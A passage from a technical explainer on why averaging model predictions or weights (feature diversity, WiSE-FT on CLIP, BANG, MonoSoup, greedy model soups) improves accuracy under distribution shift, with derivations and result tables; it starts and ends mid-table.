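| 0, 4, 2 | 4, 4, 2 | tie | $15(p/3)^6$ |

Counting ties as half and doubling the total for the two wrong classes gives an error rate of

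$$\frac{2p^5}{81} + \frac{17p^6}{729},$$

which agrees with the paper. At $p = 0.9$, averaging cuts the error from 13.5% to 2.7%, a factor of five. At $p = 0.5$ it cuts the error from 2.3% to 0.1%, a factor of about 20. The average needs at least four of its six spurious features to support the same wrong class before it can fail, and this becomes rare quickly as $p$ falls.

Rescues, where the average is right although both models are wrong, as in the animal example, account for only a small part of this gain. The two models use different features, so their errors are independent, and at $p = 0.9$ both are wrong only 1.8% of the time. Rescues can therefore account for at most 1.8 of the 10.8 percentage points. The rest comes from cases that only one model gets wrong. Lin and colleagues also found rescues on real photographs when they averaged a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version.

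### What shared spurious features cost

The same reasoning works for any number of features. Let a model use $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ spurious features, and let its margin be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of one particular wrong class. Each invariant feature adds exactly 1 to the margin. Each spurious feature adds 1, 0 or −1, with a mean of $1-p$ and the same variance for all of them. The mean margin divided by its standard deviation is therefore proportional to

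$$t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}.$$

With many features, the margin is roughly normally distributed, and for a given $p$, accuracy depends only on $t$ and increases with it.

Now average the predictions of two such models that have a share $\rho$ of their spurious features in common. The sum of their margins has twice the mean. Its variance comes from $2(1-\rho)n_s$ features that count once and $\rho n_s$ features that count twice. Doubling a contribution quadruples its variance, so the total is proportional to $2(1-\rho)n_s + 4\rho n_s = 2(1+\rho)n_s$, and

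$$t_{\text{average}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}\;t = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\;t.$$

Averaging multiplies $t$ by 1.41 if the two models share no spurious features, by 1.15 if they share half, and by 1 if they share all. The shared fraction is written $\rho$, as in the variance formula, because in this model it equals the correlation between the two margins. The factor is the square root of the effective number of members. For $M$ models with the same overlap between every pair, the factor is $\sqrt{M/(1+(M-1)\rho)}$.

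In Lin and colleagues' simulations, averaging the models' predictions was less accurate when the models shared features. With two invariant and three spurious features per model and $p = 0.9$, accuracy was 97.4% when the models shared no features and 94.0% when they shared one invariant and one spurious feature.

Under the formula, diverse spurious features are not always useful in themselves, although the paper's title suggests they are. For example, a model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features at $p = 0.9$ has a $t$ of 1.57. If its partner has 20 different spurious features and no invariant ones, the average has a $t$ of only $(0.1 \times 40 + 5)/\sqrt{40} = 1.42$. A partner that also has one invariant feature raises this to 1.58, about the same as the original model. Extra spurious features add noise, which is offset only if the partner also adds enough invariant evidence or if the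 spurious features are still informative about the class after the shift.

### Why weight averaging favours shared features

Lin and colleagues used the same model to compare prediction averaging with weight averaging. Each classifier has a mask of weights, set to 1 for the features it uses and 0 for the rest, and a linear readout that turns the selected features into logits. A feature's effect on the output is the product of its mask weight and its readout weight.

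Weight averaging averages the masks and the readouts separately, then multiplies them. If both models use a feature, its mask weights and its readout weights each add up to 2, so its coefficient is 4. If only one model uses it, both sums are 1 and so is the coefficient. Prediction averaging multiplies before adding, which gives a shared feature a coefficient of $1 + 1 = 2$ and an unshared feature a coefficient of 1. An unshared feature therefore has half the weight of a shared one in a prediction average and a quarter in a weight average.

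Let $n_{vo}$ and $n_{so}$ be the numbers of invariant and spurious features that the two models share. For weight averaging, the earlier calculation becomes

$$t_{\text{weights}} = \frac{(1-p)(2n_s + 2n_{so}) + 2n_v + 2n_{vo}}{\sqrt{2n_s + 14\,n_{so}}}.$$

The 14 arises because each shared spurious feature replaces two contributions of variance 1 with one of variance $4^2 = 16$. With 5 invariant and 20 spurious features per model and $p = 0.9$, the formulas give these values of $t$, compared with 1.57 for a single model:

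| Shared invariant features | Shared spurious features | Weight averaging | Prediction averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.02 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.71 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

Weight averaging strengthens whatever the models have in common. This is an advantage when they mostly share invariant features and a disadvantage when they mostly share spurious ones. In a simulation of the second row, the weight average was 99.9% accurate and the prediction average 98.9%. With one shared feature of each kind in the small example, the difference is slight. At $p = 0.9$, direct counting gives an error of 5.2% for weight averaging and 5.4% for prediction averaging. (The paper's proposition on this case has the two formulas the wrong way round, while its proof has them right.)

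Weight averages often beat prediction averages under distribution shift. Lin and colleagues conjecture that this happens because a task has few invariant features, so two fine-tuned models probably learn many of the same ones, but so many spurious features that the two models learn mostly different ones. Measuring the overlap directly would require knowing which features a real network uses.

The effect is also likely to be smaller in real networks than in the mathematical model, because fine-tuning makes small changes to already large weights. Lin and colleagues expanded the output of a two-layer network around its pretrained weights and found that the two kinds of average differ only in the term that multiplies the changes in the two layers. If both changes are small, their product is even smaller. The 4-to-2 weighting applies only to that product, so it should matter most when fine-tuning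 changes the weights a lot.

### The colour-patch experiment

To test the theory on trained networks, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image shows a digit and 32 patches, each in one of ten colours. In the training images, the digit determines the colour of every patch. The first patch might always be white for a 5, and the second always yellow. In the test images, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability $p$. The digit's shape is therefore an invariant feature, and the 32 patch colours are spurious features. No new colours appear in the test images, so this is a correlation shift.

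The researchers also built SingleColorMNIST, in which all 32 patches of an image have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature. On each dataset, they trained pairs of small two-layer networks from different random weights and averaged each pair's predictions. The table gives mean accuracies over 20 repetitions.

| p | 32 spurious features: single networks | Average of the two | One spurious feature: single networks | Average of the two |
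|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95.8%, 96.1% | 98.1% | 54.9%, 55.0% | 54.9% |
| 0.70 | 71.1%, 71.8% | 78.6% | 37.4%, 37.6% | 37.4% |
| 0.80 | 48.6%, 49.3% | 55.3% | 27.9%, 28.1% | 27.9% |
| 0.90 | 26.0%, 26.6% | 29.3% | 19.3%, 19.5% | 19.3% |

With 32 spurious features, averaging raises accuracy by about 7 percentage points at $p = 0.7$ and by about 3 at $p = 0.9$. With only one spurious feature, it makes almost no difference. On SingleColorMNIST at $p = 0.7$, 16 averaged networks scored 37.4%, the same as one network. All of them had learned the same colour rule, so their shared error behaves like a bias.

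Lin and colleagues tested which patches each network relied on by blacking out one patch at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. The two networks depended on different sets of patches, and their average depended on more patches than either did. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the gain comes from different features, because the two collections differ only in how many spurious features they contain.

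The networks seem to have made little use of the digit's shape. A classifier that used only the colour in SingleColorMNIST would be right with probability $1 - 0.9p$, which is 37% at $p = 0.7$ and 19% at $p = 0.9$. The networks' accuracy was almost exactly the same, although the shape would have given the right answer every time. If the same is true on MultiColorMNIST, the gain there comes from the information left in the colours, rather than from invariant evidence outweighing scattered mistakes as in the animal example. At $p = 0.7$ each patch still has the right colour 37% of the time and each of the nine wrong colours only 7% of the time, so using more patches gives a better guess. At $p = 1$ the colours would contain no information, and averaging could not help networks that used only colour.

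Adding more networks helped further, but with diminishing gains. In a separate set of runs at $p = 0.7$, one network scored 71.7%, two scored 78.9%, four 84.4%, eight 85.6% and sixteen 86.8%. A simple rule that ignored the digit and weighted all 32 patches equally would be right about 98% of the time at this $p$. The networks' accuracy levels off well below that, probably because they favour some of the same patches and neglect others.

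The experiment did not test weight averaging, because Lin and colleagues had no suitable pretrained model for these images.

### Features that break together

The theory assumes that features are orthogonal, meaning that the readout for one feature does not respond to any other. It also assumes that each spurious link breaks independently. The colour patches satisfy the second assumption by construction, but real photographs often do not. For example, taking a photograph at night changes the background, the colours and the visible texture at once.

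Even a weak tendency to break together removes much of the gain. Suppose that two models each use $n_s$ spurious features, with none in common, and that the contributions of any two spurious features have correlation $c$. The correlation between the models' margins is then

$$\frac{n_s\,c}{1+(n_s-1)\,c}.$$

With 20 features per model and $c = 0.1$, the correlation between the two models' margins is 0.69. Averaging the models then multiplies the ratio of mean margin to standard deviation by 1.09, instead of the 1.41 expected for uncorrelated margins, even though the models have no spurious feature in common. The correlation is high because each margin adds up many features, which cancels their independent variation and leaves the part they share. This may help explain why Choi and colleagues found correlated failures among medical-image encoders with quite different features.

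The theory also describes the average outcome over random breaks, but a systematic change can be much worse. If every spurious feature in the small example supports the same wrong class, the summed logits are (4, 6, 0), and the averaged model fails, as do both its members.

An older version of the test, with two classes and two colours, has this kind of shift. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) describes the task as deciding whether a digit is below 5. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied almost entirely on the colour. Averaging such networks cannot help, because they share their only important spurious feature, and with two classes, all the networks that misclassify an image give it the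 same wrong label.

### Features of unequal strength

Every feature in the mathematical model adds exactly 1 to a logit, and both models are equally confident. Lin and colleagues relaxed the second condition themselves. In the small example without overlap, suppose that one model's logits are more than five times as large as they were. That model then decides every case except its own ties, and the error of the average becomes

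$$\frac{2p^3}{27} + \frac{5p^6}{243}.$$

At $p = 0.9$ this is 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for equally confident models. The features are as diverse as before, but the less confident model contributes little to the average.

A single feature can also be too strong. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Madry, 2021) combined the predictions of models trained to use different features on Tinted STL-10, a set of photographs in which colour is a spurious feature. In the table, "Standard" is an ordinary network, BagNet processes only small patches of an image, and the edge model receives only the outlines that an edge detector finds.

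| Pair | First model | Second model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and BagNet | 17.6% | 13.5% | 16.6% |
| Standard and edge model | 17.6% | 57.3% | 44.3% |
| BagNet and edge model | 13.5% | 57.3% | 48.3% |

The colour lowers the accuracy of both the standard network and BagNet, so combining them gains nothing. The edge model uses different features from either, but it does better alone than in any combination. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that also has a spurious colour feature, combining models lowered accuracy less relative to the edge model alone. A standard network with 71.6% accuracy and an edge model with 85.7% reached 84.1% together. These results fit the earlier calculation in which a partner without invariant features lowers $t$. Someone with test data from the new distribution would keep the edge model. Without such data, it may be hard to tell which model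 to keep, since a model that relies on colour can do very well on the training distribution.

### Can training supply the missing diversity?

In the mathematical model we can assign different features to each classifier, but real networks find their features during training, and it is hard to steer them. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried several ways to make the language models in an ensemble differ from one another, including a penalty on similar internal features and extra weight on tokens that earlier members had predicted badly. On text from outside the training distribution, none of these ensembles did better than one whose members differed only by chance. On images, however, the penalty on similar features clearly improved the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the networks' combined features.

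Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* studies methods that use unlabelled data to train a set of deliberately different models. The best learning algorithm depended on the available unlabelled data, and choosing the second-best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of models did not remove these weaknesses.

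Another option is to vary the training data for a single model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports on two models that answer questions about images, fine-tuned on examples with more and more kinds of spurious correlation. Their accuracy rose on kinds they had not seen but fell on images without a spurious correlation. The models may have replaced one set of shortcuts with another.

A theorem in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) seems to support using as few features as possible, which is the opposite of diversification. If the true answer depends on only $k$ of $n$ features, a rule that also uses $k$ features and fits enough training examples will be accurate on new data too, provided the new data overlap sufficiently with the training data on all the features that either the rule or the true answer uses. The number of examples needed grows with $k \log n$, so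 adding unused features increases it only slightly. MultiColorMNIST fails the overlap condition because no training image shows a 5 whose first patch has the wrong colour. A rule that reads one patch is as sparse as possible and fits every training image, so sparsity alone does not distinguish it from a rule that reads the digit. Averaging several one-patch rules at least limits the damage when one of the patches changes.

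## A pretrained model averaged with its fine-tuned version

Lin and colleagues developed their feature model to explain WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced the method in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) to deal with a side effect of fine-tuning. Training CLIP on ImageNet made it much more accurate on ImageNet, but less accurate on sketches, paintings and other unusual pictures.

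### Moving back towards the pretrained weights

WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already do the task. CLIP can do this because its pretraining taught an image encoder and a text encoder to give similar outputs for an image and its caption. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest. The encoded captions act as the weights of an output layer, so the model is a complete classifier before any fine-tuning.

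Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on ImageNet in the ordinary way and then moved along the straight line back towards the start. With $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 (pretrained) to 1 (fine-tuned), and trying another value requires no further training. The table gives the accuracies of CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model, on ImageNet and five shifted test sets.

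| Test set | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 82.6% (0.65–0.75) |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 61.9% | 70.9% | 72.8% | 73.2% (0.70) |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and the like) | 77.6% | 65.6% | 78.7% | 80.1% (0.20–0.30) |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2% | 46.3% | 53.9% | 54.1% (0.40) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual poses) | 53.0% | 49.6% | 57.3% | 57.7% (0.40) |
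| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 49.8% | 36.7% | 52.2% | 54.6% (0.25–0.30) |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% | 63.5% (0.40) |

Picking one of the two models at random for each image would give an expected accuracy of 74.8% on ImageNet and 56.0% on the shifted sets. The weight average beats both figures by about 7 percentage points, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it also beats the better of the two models on every test set.

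The best $\alpha$ depends on the shift. It is high for ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the fine-tuning data, and low for paintings and sculptures. Tuning $\alpha$ on ImageNet alone would give about 0.7, where the mean accuracy on the shifted sets is only 60.6%. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data.

This default has drawbacks for some models. With ALIGN, $\alpha = 0.5$ raised mean accuracy on the shifted sets from 75.0% to 78.4% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 88.2% to 86.3%. On one set of video frames, the pretrained model did best, scoring 95.8%, compared with 89.7% for the average and 66.5% for the fine-tuned model.

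Averaging a fine-tuned model with a weak pretrained one can still help. On photographs of wild animals from new locations, pretrained CLIP had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 15.5%. Fine-tuning raised it to 39.9%, and averaging the two models raised it to 46.1%.

WiSE-FT also makes the choice of fine-tuning settings less risky. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart led to accuracies up to 8 points apart under shift. No setting that Wortsman and colleagues varied in ordinary fine-tuning matched the curve they obtained by changing $\alpha$. Only other forms of weight averaging did, such as a running average of the weights that starts from the pretrained model.

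### How the two models come to differ

The pretrained and fine-tuned models can make different errors, even though they share an architecture and nearly all their training, because they learned from different data with different objectives. The most useful pairs in the ImageNet experiments by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also differed in these ways. CLIP learned from captions of many kinds of pictures, while fine-tuning on ImageNet trains the model only to separate 1,000 classes, mostly in ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen cues that work in photographs, such as texture, and weaken cues that also work in drawings. The 12-point drop on ImageNet-R fits this explanation.

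Fine-tuning also changes the network's internal features. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of fine-tuned CLIP models with those of the pretrained model on ImageNet-A, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. In the checkpoint that did worst under shift, the early layers scored about 0.97 and the last layer scored 0.67. In the checkpoint that did best, the last layer scored 0.92. A larger change in the features is therefore not necessarily useful.

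Retraining only the output layer is enough to change which images the model gets right. Wortsman and colleagues found that a model retrained this way often disagreed with the original, although both used the same image encoder. By contrast, two output layers trained on the same ImageNet data were nearly alike. Because only the output layer changes, averaging the weights is equivalent to averaging the predictions.

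The average also benefited from differences in the two models' confidence, which influenced which model's prediction it matched. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the highest and second-highest logit. The fine-tuned model had the larger gap on ImageNet, where it was more accurate, and the pretrained model had the larger gap under shift. On every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, when the two models disagreed and the average matched one of them, it usually matched the pretrained model.

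### Images that only the average gets right

To study WiSE-FT, Lin and colleagues sorted the images in each test set into eight groups, according to whether the pretrained, fine-tuned and averaged models classified them correctly. The group that only the averaged model got right was much larger than the group that only the averaged model got wrong, especially under distribution shift. The latter group made up about 0.5% of every test set.

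Averaging the weights of a nonlinear network can change some answers more or less by chance, so Lin and colleagues subtracted the second group from the first. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the remaining share of images was larger than the averaged model's gain over the better of the two models, which was 1.1 and 2.4 points by the accuracies in the table. On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the share was apparently smaller than the gain, which was 1.9 and 4.3 points. The paper is inconsistent about ImageNet Sketch.

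In most corrections, one of the two original models was already right. On 10.6% of all images across the five shifted sets, the fine-tuned model was wrong, but the pretrained model and the averaged model were both right.

The subtraction probably doesn't remove all the chance cases. When both models are right, they often score the correct class far above the others, so a small disturbance rarely changes the answer. Images that both models get wrong are more likely to have nearly tied scores. The eight groups also don't show whether the two models made different mistakes, which Lin and colleagues' explanation requires.

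Lin and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. In their examples, the two models relied on different parts of the image, and the average drew on more parts than either. This suggests that the models use different features, but a heat map shows only where the evidence lies. An animal's fur and its outline can occupy the same region, although one is spurious and the other invariant. A few example images also cannot show that different features caused the corrections the researchers counted.

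They also tested the feature model by comparing weight averaging with prediction averaging. The model predicts that weight averaging will do better when both checkpoints share many invariant features. Weight averaging did better on the five shifted versions of ImageNet, for which both checkpoints have learned relevant features. It did no better on datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches little that is relevant. This agrees with the prediction, but these datasets also differ from ImageNet in many other ways.

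### When the fine-tuned model is too confident

On some test sets, the average did worse than the better of the two models on images that only one of them got right. Lin and colleagues traced this to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence. On ImageNet-A, that model was right 37% of the time but gave its chosen class an average probability of more than 70%. The pretrained model's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

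As in the feature model, the more confident checkpoint dominates the average. Suppose the pretrained model scores the correct class 2 logits above a wrong class, and the fine-tuned model scores that wrong class 3 logits above the correct one. The average then puts the wrong class ahead by half a logit. Halving all of the fine-tuned model's logits doesn't change its own predictions, but the average now puts the correct class ahead by a quarter of a logit.

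This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the pretrained model is more confident under shift. But Wortsman and colleagues retrained only the output layer and measured gaps between logits, while Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network and compared probabilities with accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole network may cause the model's overconfidence.

Dividing the fine-tuned model's logits by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but it is not enough for weight averaging. It changes only the output layer, so the average still mixes the earlier layers in the same proportions as before. A constant that calibrates the model on ImageNet is also too small for ImageNet-A, where confidence stayed above 60% while accuracy was below 40%.

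Lin and colleagues instead prevented overconfidence during fine-tuning, using a method they call BANG (balanced averaging). It uses one or both of two standard techniques, label smoothing and Mixup. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class to, say, 0.9 instead of 1. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets a label in the same proportions. The table shows mean accuracy on the five shifted sets.

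| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model alone | Averaged with the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (WiSE-FT) | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Random colour changes | 54.2% | 63.4% |
| Label smoothing | 54.3% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 56.6% | 64.9% |

With both techniques, the average also corrected more of the fine-tuned model's errors on images the pretrained model had classified correctly (13.4% of all images instead of 10.6%). ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, at 81.6%.

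Better balance may not fully explain the 1.9-point gain, because Mixup also made the fine-tuned model itself 3 points more accurate under shift. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues used the ordinary fine-tuned model and reduced its share of the average. Reducing only the output layer's share left accuracy at 63.0%. Reducing the whole network's share raised accuracy to 64.1%, recovering a little over half of the gain without a better fine-tuned model.

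This check shows that the fine-tuned model had too much influence at $\alpha = 0.5$, but not that its confidence was the only cause. A lower $\alpha$ curbs confidence but also restores more of the pretrained model's features. The check amounts to WiSE-FT with $\alpha$ chosen from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 separately for each shifted test set. The same choice applied to Wortsman and colleagues' published accuracies gives 63.9%, almost the same result. With one $\alpha$ for all five sets, the best figure is 63.5%.

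### Robust fine-tuning since WiSE-FT

Many newer methods change the fine-tuning itself. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares its method with several of these and still includes WiSE-FT as a baseline. One of them, FLYP, keeps CLIP's original training objective and turns the class labels into captions. CaRot adds a second objective, which trains the model to match the predictions of a running average of its own weights, so it uses weight averaging during training, while WiSE-FT uses it afterward.

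Averaging can also be combined with a better fine-tuning method. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes a training penalty that favours simpler functions. The penalty improved two sizes of CLIP on ImageNet and all five shifted sets, and the researchers also tested the resulting models with WiSE-FT's interpolation.

Researchers still disagree about how to set $\alpha$ in practice. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a model for finding fashion products, tried ten values and chose one using its evaluation benchmarks. The paper argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. But choosing $\alpha$ this way uses information that would be unavailable if the new data were unknown.

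*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports a WiSE-FT model with 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet but only 47.6% on ImageNet-A, below the pretrained model's 50.1%. These figures are close to Wortsman and colleagues' results at $\alpha = 0.7$, so a comparison with "WiSE-FT" means little without the value of $\alpha$. In the same paper, the pretrained, fine-tuned and averaged models all had practically zero accuracy on images that an attacker had altered to fool the model. The gains from averaging on natural shifts therefore do not extend to deliberate attacks.

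### One fine-tuned checkpoint instead of seventy

WiSE-FT shrinks every part of the fine-tuning update by the same factor. MonoSoup, the method in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, treats large and small parts differently. For each layer, it takes the change in the weights, $\Delta W$, and splits it by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components with sizes $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ The $k$ largest components form $\Delta W_{\text{high}}$ and the rest form $\Delta W_{\text{low}}$. The new weights are

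$$W_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{high}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{low}}, \qquad \lambda = r + (1-r)\,c,$$

where $r = (\sigma_{k+1}/\sigma_1)^2$ and $c = \lVert\Delta W_{\text{low}}\rVert / \lVert\Delta W\rVert$. If the largest of the small components is a fifth as large as $\sigma_1$, and the small components together hold a quarter of the update's squared size, then $r = 0.04$, $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.52$. The method can set $k$ automatically from how evenly the sizes are spread, or so that the large components hold a fixed share of the squared size.

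Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so MonoSoup always moves the model back towards its pretrained weights. When the factors are equal, MonoSoup is the same as WiSE-FT at $\alpha = 0.5$. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues deleted the small components from CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, accuracy fell on both ordinary and shifted images, even though 95% of the squared size remained.

They tested the method on 70 fine-tuned checkpoints of CLIP ViT-B/32, a version of the model above that uses larger image patches. For four of these checkpoints, the table shows ImageNet accuracy, followed by mean accuracy on the five shifted sets.

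| Checkpoint | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT | MonoSoup, 80% in large components | MonoSoup, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 80.4 / 48.0 | 78.7 / 49.1 | 80.0 / 50.0 | 80.3 / 48.9 |
| Best under shift | 78.1 / 50.7 | 78.1 / 51.5 | 78.3 / 51.6 | 78.2 / 50.9 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 75.0 / 38.6 | 78.0 / 45.8 | 77.8 / 46.5 | 77.4 / 45.2 |
| Worst under shift | 76.5 / 36.7 | 77.1 / 45.2 | 78.6 / 44.2 | 78.0 / 42.8 |

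Plain WiSE-FT gives most of the improvement under shift and beats the automatic version on all four checkpoints. It had an advantage because the researchers picked its $\alpha$ by accuracy on the shifted sets. The automatic version doesn't need data from those sets, and it kept more ImageNet accuracy in three of the four cases.

MonoSoup also worked on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Fine-tuning on English mathematics problems lowered the model's mean accuracy on similar problems in eight languages from 32.6% to 30.6%, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8%. On harder variants of the English problems, MonoSoup improved three fine-tuned models by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The 9.2-point gains mentioned in the paper's text are measured against the model before fine-tuning and come mostly from fine-tuning itself.

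MonoSoup reached 51.6% under shift with a single checkpoint, compared with 51.4% for the average of all 70 fine-tuned models, which scored 79.9% on ImageNet. This fits the suggestion in the paper's title that one checkpoint can replace a whole soup, but MonoSoup reached 51.6% only with the checkpoint that was already best on the shifted sets. Finding that checkpoint takes 70 training runs and shifted test data. Starting from the checkpoint that was best on ImageNet, which is the realistic choice, MonoSoup reached at most 50.0% under shift.

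A second comparison, using checkpoints whose fine-tuning started directly from CLIP's caption-based classifier, is more favourable. A soup of 48 of them scored 52.0% under shift, while a single checkpoint scored 52.5% with WiSE-FT and 53.1% with MonoSoup. Averaging two fine-tuned checkpoints before applying MonoSoup raised its score to 53.8%. The soup of 48 was still more accurate on ImageNet, at 79.7% against about 79% for the others. The researchers did not move the soup back towards the pretrained weights in the same way.

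These results weaken the case for training dozens of similar checkpoints when the pretrained weights are available. The case for diversity still holds, because even a single fine-tuned checkpoint is averaged with the pretrained model, which was trained on different data and with a different objective. The gain from averaging two fine-tuned checkpoints before adding the pretrained model suggests that those two also differed in useful ways.

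Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also merged all 2,415 pairs of the 70 checkpoints with ModelStock, which averages two updates and shrinks the result more when the updates point in different directions. Many merged models were worse than the better member of the pair, and the consistent gains came from pairs with well-aligned updates. This seems to favour merging similar models, although alignment measures similarity in the weights rather than in the errors. Poorly aligned pairs may also do badly because one member is weak, since the 70 checkpoints' scores ranged from 36.7% to 50.7% under shift.

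## Model soups from a hyperparameter sweep

People who fine-tune a model seldom know in advance which hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, will work best. Examples are the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and the strength of data augmentation, which randomly crops or distorts the training images. They usually run a sweep, fine-tuning the pretrained model many times with different settings and keeping the most accurate result. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the weights of the models from such sweeps. MonoSoup may remove the need to train dozens of models just to average them, but someone who has run a sweep already has those models.

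### The uniform and greedy recipes

A uniform soup is the plain average of all the models in the sweep. It is only safe if none of them is bad, because every model gets the same share. The greedy recipe uses a validation set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training, to decide which models to include:

1. Sort the models by validation accuracy, and start the soup with the best one.
2. Average the next model on the list with those already in the soup, and measure the validation accuracy of the result.
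3. Keep the new model if accuracy has not fallen. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the list.

Suppose that a sweep produced four models, A to D, with the accuracies in this invented example:

| Candidate | Its own accuracy | Average tested | Accuracy of the average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | A | 80.0% | keep |
| B | 79.6% | A, B | 80.5% | keep |
| C | 79.1% | A, B, C | 80.3% | discard |
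| D | 78.2% | A, B, D | 80.6% | keep |

The final soup is the average of A, B and D. D is the weakest of the four models but still improves the soup, perhaps because it makes different mistakes from A and B. The recipe thus accounts for both quality and independence without measuring independence. The recipe never goes back to C, so the result depends on the order of the list.

The greedy soup cannot do worse than the best single model on the validation set, because it starts from that model and adds another only if validation accuracy does not fall. It can still do worse on other data.

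### Seventy-two CLIP models

For their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with randomly drawn settings. Learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and training lasted 4 to 16 passes through the data. They also varied augmentation, label smoothing and Mixup. They used about 2% of the ImageNet training images as the validation set. The greedy soup included five models. The last column of the table gives mean accuracy on the same five shifted test sets as in the WiSE-FT experiments.

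| Method | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Prediction average | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Greedy soup, models in random order | 80.79% | 51.30% |
| Greedy prediction average | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The greedy soup beats the best single model by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points under distribution shift. It nearly matches the average of all the models' predictions, which takes 72 times as much computation. The uniform soup is slightly less accurate than the best single model on ImageNet, but much more accurate than the typical model in it. *LiNeS* (2024) reports a mean individual accuracy of 77.98% for the 70 checkpoints it averaged from this sweep.

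Choosing models by ordinary validation accuracy reduced robustness somewhat. The greedy soup scored 1.1 points higher than the uniform soup on ImageNet but 0.7 points lower under distribution shift. When predictions were averaged instead of weights, greedy selection raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered accuracy under shift by 1.3. Trying the models in random order, rather than most accurate first, recovered most of the greedy soup's loss under shift. The models that do best on ImageNet may rely more on features that work only there.

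Choosing a single model involves the same trade-off. The two best models on ImageNet differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under shift. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues retested 70 of the models and confirmed the soups' accuracies to within about 0.1 points. Their most robust single checkpoint matched the greedy soup under shift, but the soup has the practical advantage of not needing shifted data to reach this level.

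### A larger image model and text tasks

The gains shrink when the single models are already very accurate. Wortsman and colleagues had 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G, a much larger vision transformer pretrained on Google's JFT-3B image collection. The greedy recipe kept 14 of them, which covered a wide range of learning rates, loss functions and augmentation methods. The soup scored 90.94% on ImageNet, beating the previous record of 90.88%. The model with the best validation accuracy scored 90.72%, or about 110 fewer correct answers on the 50,000 test images. Accuracy under distribution shift rose from 84.38% for that model to 85.02% for the soup, while a greedy average of the models' predictions reached only 84.33%.

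The results were weaker on text. The researchers fine-tuned five language models from the BERT and T5 families on four classification tasks, with 32 runs for each combination of model and task. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations and tied with it in the other 10. The table shows some of the scores. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive. The CoLA score is a correlation times 100, so a model that guesses scores about 0.

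| Model and task | Best single model | Uniform soup | Greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|
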